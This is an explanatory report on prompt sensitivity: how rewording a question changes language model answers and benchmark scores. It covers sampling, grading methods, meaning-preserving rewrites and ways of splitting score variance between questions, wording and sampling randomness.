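# Prompt-Induced Variance: How Wording and Style Change a Language Model's Performance

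## Prompts, answers and scores

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or test scores vary when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People write to these models in many styles, from full, formal sentences to a hurried line without capitals. When a question has one right answer, most of them would expect the model's answer not to depend on the style.

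Here is an invented illustration. One person writes, "My train departs at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. At what time will I arrive?" The model answers 16:25, which is right. Another person writes, "hey, train's at 14:50 & takes 95 mins, when do i get in?" and the model answers 16:35. Both messages give the same departure time and the same duration, so both have the same correct answer. Only the style differs. (No real model produced these answers, and a current one would very probably get both right.)

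Whether that should worry anyone depends on how much wording changes the performance of real models across many questions. Measuring this means separating the effect of wording from other causes, because a model can give two different answers to the same message, and some questions are hard however they are phrased. The stakes also matter, since a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong arrival time that leaves someone waiting an hour at a station. One claim is that wording matters most in high-stakes tasks where models are already prone to hallucination (fluent statements that are false or that their sources do not support) or to drift (a gradual departure from the instructions, the facts or earlier answers over a long conversation).

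### How a model arrives at an answer

A model receives the user's text as tokens, which are chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and notes that different models split the same sentence differently. Until recently, models would confidently miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters. The two messages about the train also reach the model as different sequences of numbers, with no label marking them as equivalent.

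The model uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, a model might follow the words "The study found that" with "participants" 8% of the time, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it reaches a token that marks the end. Each token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. An answer that begins "The train arrives at 16:3" is already wrong unless the model later corrects itself.

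How the software picks the token is a separate choice from how the model computes the probabilities. The main control is a setting called temperature. Behind each probability lies a raw score, $z_i$ for token $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before the software converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works this through for the words "The dog chased" and a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "cat", "ball" and "car", with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The formula then gives:

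| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The paper gives "cat" a probability of about 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5, but its own scores yield 0.86. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, while raising it spreads probability more evenly. *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out mathematically how sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, as the temperature approaches zero. Greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text. It also doesn't guarantee the most probable answer as a whole, because it chooses each token without considering the ones that follow.

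Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities has the opposite problem. Each odd token is unlikely, but there are many of them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at every step, the chance of drawing at least one in a 500-token answer is $1-(1-0.03)^{500}$, which is practically 1. All the later text then builds on that token. Changing the temperature does not remove these tokens, because each keeps some probability. Many systems therefore also exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95, so the number of tokens kept grows when the model's distribution is flat and shrinks when it is peaked.

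A user who sends an identical prompt twice may therefore get two different answers. This variation is sampling randomness, and setting the temperature to zero almost eliminates it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine governments and the European Union, warns evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Some models do not offer a temperature setting. Barolo points out that GPT-5 replaced it with a control over how much reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. That reasoning is generated text too, so many token choices can come between the question and the reply.

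In the train example, one right answer and one wrong answer do not show that the wording was to blame, because wording only changes the probability of each possible answer, and the model samples from those answers at random. Suppose the formal message gets the right answer 90% of the time over many tries and the casual one 80%. Somebody who tries each once will see "formal right, casual wrong" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. About three in ten of the pairs that disagree would therefore make the casual message look better, even though it is less accurate.

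### The question and the prompt that carries it

In this report, a prompt is the entire text that goes into the model. In the train example, that means the question together with everything that surrounds it. In ordinary talk, a prompt is whatever the user typed, and some researchers have used the word more narrowly. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques and their vocabulary, points out that in the text "Translate English to French: llama" an influential early paper counted only "llama" as the prompt and called the rest a task description. More recent work, including the survey, uses the word as this report does.

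A prompt can contain much more than the user's message. Companies that build applications on a language model usually put a system prompt before that message. It gives standing instructions about the assistant's role, tone and limits, and the user often never sees it. The prompt also includes earlier turns of the conversation, up to the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once (its context window). Someone who pastes the same question into two different apps therefore sends two different prompts, even if both apps run the same model.

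To put thousands of questions to a model, evaluators use a template, a fixed text with a slot in it. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}", where software replaces the slot with each tweet in turn. Templates that look interchangeable may differ in small ways. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, examines a puzzle over published scores. It compares how three programs present the same question from MMLU, a widely used test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The test's original code begins with a sentence that names the subject, followed by the question. Stanford's program keeps that sentence, with an extra space, and writes "Question:" before the question. The third program, from the non-profit EleutherAI, omits the opening sentence and adds "Choices:" above the options.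 The wording of the question and its four options is the same in all three.

So style can enter a prompt through the evaluator's template or the user's wording. An evaluator who edits the template changes the prompt for every question, while a user who writes casually changes only their own. Results from an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

Many prompts also contain worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. A prompt that reads "Night: Noche" on one line and "Morning:" on the next contains one example and no instruction, but the task is clearly to translate English into Spanish. Evaluators usually give five worked examples with each MMLU question; a prompt with none is "zero-shot". Examples show the form of the answer as well as the task, which helps a good deal with base models. Base models have finished only the first stage of training, and they tend to continue a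 piece of text rather than follow an instruction in it. Evaluators who use examples must also decide which ones to include and in what order.

### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a method for grading the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the proportion of answers graded correct. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer to question $i$ is graded correct and 0 otherwise, accuracy over $n$ questions is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$. When evaluators ask each question several times to average out sampling randomness, $s_i$ is the fraction of those tries graded correct. Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test, so 30% is a poor score.

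A difference between two accuracies can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of one of them. A rise from 50% to 55% is 5 percentage points but a 10% improvement, and a reader who confuses the two can misjudge how much wording matters. Hugging Face found that one early model, LLaMA-65B, scored 48.8% on MMLU under one grading program and 63.7% under another. The company's post calls this a 30% difference, which is correct as a share of the lower score, but the gap is 14.9 percentage points.

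*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Neither automatically covers other wordings of the same questions. If an evaluator has used a single template, the score is known to hold only for that template until someone tests another. Even when two wordings produce the same score, the model may be getting different questions right. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 questions right with each wording. If the 30 it misses with one wording are all different from the 30 it misses with the other, then switching wordings changes whether it gets 60 of the questions right, but its accuracy stays at 70%.

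Grading is difficult because a correct answer can be written in many ways. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the "Key Problem" and point out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators work around this problem in several ways, and their choice affects results enough that researchers dispute how much of the reported sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

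One way is to read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities, without having it write anything. The evaluator gives the train question with options (A for 16:15, B for 16:25, C for 16:35, D for 17:25), ends the prompt with "Answer:", and checks the probability of each letter as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmarking exercise on Arabic and Islamic culture, scores its multiple-choice questions this way. Because the method ignores every token outside the list, a model can earn a point for a letter it wouldn't have written. In Hugging Face's example, the correct letter is more probable than the other three, so the model earns the point, although the next token it would have produced was "Zygote".

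Other evaluators score the full text of each option by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. This penalises long options, since every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. An option of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each comes to 0.125 and loses to a one-token option at 0.2. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, corrects for this by normalising for length; dividing each sum by the number of tokens would reverse the order in the example. All these variants need access to the probabilities, which the developers of many commercial models do not provide. For that reason, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) switched to having models write out a letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* grades models with downloadable weights by their probabilities and closed models by their written answers.

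The simplest way to grade a written answer is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the key. If the key is "16:25", a strict program will mark both "4:25 pm" and "twenty-five past four" wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how evaluators either require a rigid phrase such as "The answer is:" or write search patterns that look for the answer anywhere in the reply. Both methods can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. A chatty question may well draw a chatty reply, and the program could then record a loss of accuracy even though the model got the arithmetic right.

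For answers that no program can check, such as an explanation or a summary, evaluators use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output, usually against a rubric (a written list of what each grade requires). An LLM judge can accept "twenty-five past four". It can also be wrong, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The judge also works from a prompt, which contains the rubric, the question and the answer, so the wording of any of them may shift the grade.

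## When two prompts ask the same question

To blame a wrong answer on a prompt's wording, an evaluator has to show that the two versions of the prompt ask for the same thing. Otherwise, a different answer may be the right response to a different question. A meaning-preserving change to a prompt is one that leaves both the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. Here, the people making such changes are users and evaluators who want a correct answer, unlike someone who words a prompt to defeat a model's safeguards and get a forbidden answer.

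### Two tests of sameness

The stricter test, which comes from the philosophy of language, is whether two sentences have the same truth conditions, meaning that no situation could make one true and the other false. "The train takes 95 minutes" and "The journey lasts 95 minutes" pass. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) aim for this standard in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, a study of 23 models. To vary the vocabulary, they have a language model replace words with synonyms. To vary the grammar, they use a parser (a program that identifies subjects, objects and clauses) to find sentences that allow a particular transformation, such as active to passive, and then have the language model make the change.

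In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a looser, task-centred test of whether a rewrite preserves meaning. Their software alters the questions in existing benchmarks, and an alteration passes if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to answer it. The sentences themselves need not be equivalent, so the alterations include some that would fail a test based on truth conditions, such as adding a persona or an emotional phrase.

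The table applies both tests to the question about the train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, and to one real item from MMLU.

| Change | Same truth conditions? | Same answer, nothing needed lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "95 mintues" | Yes, if the reader sees through the slip | Yes |
| Adding "please" | Yes | Yes |
| Adding "I'm a nurse" | No, this is a new claim | Yes |
| Adding "I think it's 16:35" | No, this is a new claim | Yes |
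| Adding "answer briefly" | Does not apply to an instruction | Yes for an arrival time, not always for an explanation |
| "Hierarchy of needs" becomes "Ladder of necessities" | No | No, although the key is still D |

A typing error is harmless only if the reader can tell what the writer meant. Someone who types 59 instead of 95 has asked a different question, whose answer is 15:49. Adding "please" changes almost nothing but style, since it makes no claim about the world and doesn't affect the arithmetic.

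A stated profession is harder to classify, because whether it preserves the prompt's meaning depends on the question. Being a nurse makes no difference to when a train arrives, but it may well change the best answer to "How should I treat this burn?", because a nurse can use equipment and vocabulary that most people don't have. A stated opinion such as "I think it's 16:35" doesn't change the sum but suggests a wrong answer. It passes the task-centred test because Romanou and colleagues define that test by what a change removes or alters, and an opinion only adds. Still, it would be odd to call it style. If the model then answers 16:35, it has followed a suggestion, and evaluators should count that separately from a response to spelling or layout.

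"Answer briefly" is an extra instruction. The correct arrival time is still 16:25, but if the question asks for an explanation and the rubric awards points for detail, a short answer will lose points even though it does exactly what the user wanted. The instruction may even make the model less accurate at arithmetic, because it has less text in which to work out the answer.

### A rewrite that broke the question

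The last row of the table is Kostić and colleagues' own illustration of their method. The MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option is D, "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory. After the synonym swap, D reads "Ladder of necessities". Each new word is a fair substitute for the old one, but the phrase no longer names the theory. The swap also damaged the wrong options, turning "Expectancy-value", another theory of motivation, into "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model made these changes despite instructions to keep specialist terms.

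The question tests whether the model can connect a description with a name, and the rewrite removed the name. A wrong answer to the rewritten question is therefore poor evidence that the model is sensitive to style. An evaluator who looked only at the answer key would still accept the item, because the key still gives D and someone who knows Maslow would probably choose it.

Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, so readers can't tell from the paper how many other questions were damaged in the same way. Damaged questions may account for some of the drop in accuracy they measured after swapping words. Their grammatical rewrites kept "Hierarchy of needs" intact because they rearrange words instead of replacing them, which may partly explain why those rewrites lowered accuracy less.

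Near-synonyms are especially risky in medicine. *Prompt Engineering* (2025), a thesis on the vocabulary of prompts, treats "sepsis" as a more specific synonym of "infection". But sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and most infections never lead to it, so replacing "infection" with "sepsis" in a prompt describes a sicker patient.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Romanou and colleagues checked whether their alterations removed crucial information from the questions. They tested the four kinds that seemed most likely to do damage: typing errors, deleted common words (such as "of" and "to"), merged words and split words. For each kind, GPT-5 compared 100 original questions with their altered versions on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 pairs in all. It found five failures, so the paper reports that 99.8% were preserved. The failures came from damage to words and symbols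 that express the logic of a question. For example, splitting "greater than" can destroy a comparison, and deleting "of" can leave the relation between two quantities unclear.

That figure deserves less weight than it first seems to. According to the main text, the judge examined every type of alteration, but the appendix describes this check only for those four. In a separate check, three annotators rated the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time. As described in the appendix, neither check covers personas or emotional phrases.

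Three human experts judged 35 pairs for each kind of alteration and each benchmark, and they agreed with one another on about 89% of cases. If that figure refers to the yes-or-no question, at least one expert must have thought that something crucial was missing in each of the other 11%. The experts therefore seem to have found losses far more often than the judge, which found 5 in 2,400.

A question can also become harder to read even when its correct answer stays the same. Under Brittlebench's default settings, each word has a 50% chance of a typing error. A patient reader may well still work out the right answer, but the question is less clear, and few people write like that.

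Some researchers discard doubtful rewrites before testing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which of two things a model chooses to protect, such as an unframed watercolour or a spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain on both. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 such questions, two other models judged each rewrite independently, and the analysis covers 262 accepted rewrites. The researchers detected no reliable shift in the choices of the four models they tested. Those models may be steady, but a strict filter may also remove the rewrites most likely to change an answer.

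### Whether any style is free of information

A linguist might object to treating differently worded prompts as the same question. Readers can infer from wording what kind of text they are reading and who is likely to read the reply, and language models learn from text in which wording, kind of text and audience are correlated. For example, terse technical questions tend to be followed by technical answers, and casual questions by casual ones. On this view, a model that responds to style is using evidence about the kind of text and its audience.

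Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) make the idea more precise in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, using three notions from cognitive semantics, a branch of linguistics that studies how phrasing shapes interpretation. A prompt can activate a frame (which relation to look for), make part of the information salient, and select a construal (what sort of problem this is). In one experiment, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. It judges the same pair under four prompts, one neutral and three that stress support, contradiction and missing information respectively.

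The theory predicts that a prompt stressing contradiction will produce more contradiction labels, whereas if wording only added noise, the labels would change in no particular direction. Across this and two other tasks, Kim and colleagues report measurable shifts in the labels, in the evidence that models select and in how answers relate to their support. But stressing contradiction is much closer to giving a new instruction than omitting a capital letter is, so the experiments support the objection better for instructions than for style.

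But a user who asks for a fact wants the same fact whatever the style of the question. Romanou and colleagues argue that a difference in tokens is irrelevant to the user, who expects the same output. A casual question may reasonably get a casual answer, but the arrival time it gives should be the same. The objection may explain why style changes answers, but it doesn't justify a wrong one. It is stronger when someone asks for advice or an explanation, because the best answer then depends on who will read it, and a hint about the reader is part of the question.

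### Style and the quality of the question

Evaluators also have to separate a prompt's style from the quality of its question, which has three parts. A question is clear if a reader can tell what the writer wants to know, complete if it contains everything needed to answer it, and more specific the more it narrows down the subject and the kind of answer. "My journey takes 95 minutes, so when do I arrive?" is clear but incomplete, because it doesn't give the departure time. "Tell me about trains" is clear and complete but hardly specific.

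Models score lower when a prompt is unclear, incomplete or contradictory. In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), researchers made the descriptions of programming tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The models' success rates fell, often significantly, and 60–90% of the code that compiled did the wrong thing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compares factual questions with versions that leave out the thing the question is about. The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete versions. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong when the information was removed, and 20 went from wrong to right.

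Adding information to a question changes more than its style, though this is easier to overlook than removing the question's subject. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to find underspecified questions, which have no single interpretation unless the reader has more context. The question in their title leaves open which championship it means. Such questions make up between 16% and more than half of several widely used benchmarks. When the researchers rewrote them to be fully specified and kept the answer key fixed, scores rose consistently. These rewrites would pass Brittlebench's test because they keep the expected answer and remove nothing, but they also add information the model needs. A fair test of style has to exclude rewrites that add needed information as well as those that remove it.

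More detail does not always help. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) found that the effect of a more specific prompt varied with the task and the model. In *Prompt Engineering*, raising the specificity of nouns beyond an optimal range made little difference, while more specific verbs lowered performance on reasoning tasks.

### Whether vague questions make wording matter more

Style can change scores even when the quality of the question stays fixed, and the size of the change may depend on that quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 92% of clear questions right when they are written formally and 90% when they are written casually, but 70% and 55% of vague questions. The gap is 2 points for clear questions and 15 for vague ones. A researcher who tested only clear questions would correctly conclude that style has an effect, but would badly underestimate it for vague questions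 if they assumed it was the same size.

There is good evidence that rewording has an effect beyond sampling randomness. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares LLM judges' agreement across reworded prompts with their agreement when an identical prompt is repeated. This accounts for sampling randomness, which Romanou and colleagues could not do because they ran each question only once in each form. Rewording lowered agreement on all four grading tasks. On the study's scale, the drop was 0.181 for coherence and between 0.034 and 0.057 for factuality, preference and relevance. These figures measure the judges' consistency and don't show whether their judgements were correct.

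It is harder to say whether the size of the effect depends on prompt quality. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They wrote or collected ten minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, and ten that state the task and the permitted answers. They tried both sets on three LLaMA models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. With the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU averaged 43.6% across the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 14.4 percentage points. Across the instruction prompts, it averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. For the instruction-trained version, the standard deviation was 20.7 points across the minimal prompts and 0.7 across the instruction prompts.

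The variation among the minimal prompts came largely from some of them failing outright. Prompts that led the model to give the answer letters a below-average probability scored about 22%, no better than guessing, while the others scored about 53%. These averages imply that three of the ten failed. When a prompt never mentions the permitted answers, the model may give all of them tiny probabilities, making the choice between them close to arbitrary. The smaller differences among the better prompts can't be explained by scores near 100% having little room to vary, since those prompts scored only 57%.

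The pattern has exceptions. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B varied by 11.9 points across the instruction prompts and 5.1 across the minimal ones, and its average accuracy was lower with the instructions. In sorting news stories by topic, all three base models did worse with instructions. Pecher and colleagues conclude that underspecification accounts for a large part of prompt sensitivity, and that instructions alone don't remove it. Their experiment varies how well the template specifies the task but keeps the questions inside it the same, so it can't show what happens when a user's own question is vague.

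In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) study requirements that a developer leaves unstated, such as that a travel assistant should mention visas. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated ten of them, and measured how often the output of three models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met each stated and unstated requirement. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But success on unstated requirements varied from prompt to prompt, with an average standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the gap widened to 7.9 points for unstated requirements against 0.8 for stated ones.

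This is weaker evidence about style than it looks, because each prompt lists a different set of ten requirements, so the variation comes partly from what else the prompt asks for. Stating everything is not necessarily better either, because the models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one, but with 19 in one prompt the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

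Even so, the two studies make it hard to argue that wording has the same size of effect at every level of quality. This may not hold to the same extent for current models, since the newest ones in either study date from around the start of 2025. Neither Pecher and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran the decisive experiment, which would write complete and incomplete versions of the same questions in several styles and compare the gaps between styles.

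The result would matter to ordinary users, who often leave details out of their questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. If wording matters more when a question is incomplete, tests on complete questions will understate how much phrasing affects the answers these users get.

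## How variation from wording is separated and measured

Suppose an evaluator has written several wordings of each question and checked that they mean the same thing. The model answers every question in every wording, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The scores form a grid, with a row for each question and a column for each wording. They vary with question difficulty and sampling randomness as well as wording, so the evaluator has to separate the effect of wording from the other two.

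### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When each answer is marked 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. It peaks at 0.25, when a model gets half the answers right, and falls to zero when it gets them all right or all wrong.

Romanou and colleagues divide this variance into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the wording. They use an identity that statisticians call the law of total variance. Write $y_{ij}$ for the mark on question $i$ in wording $j$, $\bar y_i$ for that question's average across wordings, and $\bar y$ for the average of the whole grid. The distance of any mark from the overall average then has two parts:

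$$y_{ij}-\bar y=(\bar y_i-\bar y)+(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel out over the grid, because the distances of a row's marks from the row's own average always add up to zero. With $n$ questions and $k$ wordings, what remains is:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y)^2}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2}_{\text{within questions}}$$

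The between-questions term is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, so it reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model. The within-questions term is large when the model's answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the wording changes. The brittleness score is the within-questions term divided by the total.

Two invented grids show what the score measures and what it doesn't. Each grid has four questions in four wordings, and the grids differ only in question 3.

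| | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Question 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Accuracy of each wording | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 75%, 75%, 25%, 25% |

In Grid A, half the marks are 1, so the total variance is 0.25. The questions' averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their squared distances from 0.5 are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the variance between questions is 0.125. Within questions, the second and third rows each have a variance of 0.25 and the other two have none, so the average is also 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125 / 0.25, or 50%. Every wording has an accuracy of 50%, so the spread (the gap between the best and worst wording) is zero. Anyone who compared only the four accuracies would conclude that wording made no difference, although half the questions switch between right and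 wrong.

Grid B has the same four question averages as Grid A, so both variance terms and the brittleness score are unchanged, but its spread is 50 percentage points. Suppose the first two wordings are formal and the last two casual. In Grid A, casual wording helps question 3 and hurts question 2, which is wording noise that a user can't act on. Grid B shows a systematic style effect, so a user would do better to write formally.

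The score can't separate these cases because Romanou and colleagues treat the wordings as nested within questions, as if each question had its own unrelated set, so their statistical model has no term for a wording's average effect across all questions. Nesting makes some sense for random typing errors, which affect different words in each question, but less for a change that is identical everywhere, such as adding quotation marks around the prompt. When every question appears in the same set of wordings, an evaluator can split the within-questions term again, into the variance of the wordings' average scores and a remainder called the interaction between question and wording. These two parts are 0 and 0.125 in Grid A, and 0.0625 each in Grid B.

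The interaction in Grid B isn't zero because the formal style improves the model's performance on questions 2 and 3 but makes no difference on questions 1 and 4. The model doesn't do better with the casual style on any question. Interaction therefore includes both wording noise and differences in how much a style helps from question to question, even when the same style is never worse.

Because the brittleness score is a share, it also doesn't show how large the total variance is. If a model always gets 96 of 100 questions right and gets the other four right in half of the wordings, its accuracy is 98% and its total variance is 0.0196. The within-questions term is 0.01, so the brittleness score is 51%. That is slightly higher than in Grid A, where the wording changed the marks on half the questions instead of one in 25. This matters for interpreting Romanou and colleagues' result that wording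 accounts for up to half of a model's variance, since a strong model can have a high brittleness score because it gets very few questions wrong in every wording.

### Separating wording from sampling randomness

The calculation so far assumes that running the model again would give the same marks in the grid. Suppose instead that the model answers a question correctly half the time, whatever the wording, and the evaluator asks it once in each of four wordings. There are 16 equally likely rows of marks, from 0000 to 1111. Two have no variance, eight have one mark that differs from the rest and a variance of 0.1875, and six are split evenly and have a variance of 0.25. The average variance is 0.1875. On a long test of such questions, the brittleness score would be about 75%, even though wording had no effect.

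Romanou and colleagues give a fuller version of their split that deals with this. Let $D$ stand for the question, $P$ for the wording and $R$ for the run:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

Here the wording term compares a question's average over many runs in one wording with its average over many runs in another. The last term is the variation between runs of an identical prompt. With only one run per wording, the two terms can't be separated, so any sampling randomness is counted as variation from wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their wording component an upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero, the bound is probably close to the actual variation from wording. It may be looser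 for GPT-5, which has no temperature setting.

For the question the model answers correctly half the time, averaging ten runs of each wording reduces the variance wrongly attributed to wording from 0.1875 to about 0.019.

A test with identical prompts shows how large this false effect could be. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in exactly the same words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers was true or false. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the paper's finding. GPT-5 mini, tested in mid-2025, averaged 80% accuracy. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and its verdict changed at least once on the other 13.2%. Its verdict was therefore the same every time on 86.8% of the hypotheses, compared with 80.2% for GPT-3.5 a year earlier. In The Brighter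 Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, Cicek says that ChatGPT judged several hypotheses true five times and false five times.

These figures bound the share of variance that comes from sampling. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A hypothesis whose verdict changed has a variance of at least 0.09 (one odd answer in ten) and at most 0.25 (an even split). Multiplying these limits by 13.2% gives an average sampling variance between 0.012 and 0.033, or roughly 7% to 21% of the total. A study that ran ten different wordings once each would report a brittleness score in that range even if the wording made no difference to the model.

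Other measures are open to the same mistake. Accuracy across the ten identical rounds ranged from 78% to 81%, a spread of about three points with no change in wording. The 72.9% is effectively a worst-case score, since it counts only hypotheses judged correctly on every attempt, and it is seven points below the average accuracy. Chance may not explain all of the variation, because the differences among the ten repeats in the 2024 round were statistically significant (p = 0.002), which is odd for identical prompts. Perhaps something about the service or the conversation changed between repeats.

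For open-ended writing, sampling can matter more than the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variance in creative output among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. The prompt accounts for 36.4% of the variance in originality, and sampling for 10.6%. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4.2% and sampling for 33.7%. According to the paper, an analysis that ignores sampling attributes some of the variance from sampling to prompts and models. The paper treats prompts as a way to steer quality, so the prompt's share probably includes the effects of changes in meaning as well as wording.

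Some researchers measure variation from sampling and variation from wording in separate experiments instead of running every wording many times. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) first asks a model each question ten times in one wording and takes the standard deviation of the answers. It then asks the question at temperature zero in 30 wordings, which combine three tones with ten phrasings of a persona, and takes the standard deviation again. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers in the repeated runs, for instance because it refuses, the study records the sampling figure as undefined, because a zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly stable.

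This design needs far fewer runs, but its estimate of the variation from wording may not match what users see. Suppose one wording gives the right letter a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, with nearly all the rest on a single wrong letter. At temperature zero, the model answers correctly with the first wording and incorrectly with the second. At temperature 1, a user who asked many times with each wording would see accuracy differ by about two percentage points.

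The number of repeats needed depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. For estimating accuracy, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a rule from Miller (2024). The evaluator runs 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each, then calculates the average variance within a question and the variance between the questions' averages. There are enough repeats when the within-question variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the between-question variance. At the upper end of the estimate for ChatGPT, the within-question variance would be about 0.033 and the between-question variance about 0.13. Dividing the within-question variance by five repeats would reduce it to about 0.007.

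That would be enough to measure accuracy, but possibly not to measure the effect of wording. If the true variance from wording were 0.01, a leftover sampling variance of 0.007 would be 70% as large. A study of prompt sensitivity has to compare sampling variance with the variance from wording, which may be much smaller than the variance from differences in question difficulty.

### Why the best wording differs from question to question

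Grids A and B have the same amount of variation within questions, but only Grid B has one wording that is consistently better. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, offers a set of measures that distinguishes these cases. Local variance is the variance of one question's score across wordings, averaged over the questions. When answers are scored 0 or 1 on a single dataset, it equals the within-questions term in Romanou and colleagues' split, so it is 0.125 for both grids. When there are several datasets, Sadrieh weights them equally.

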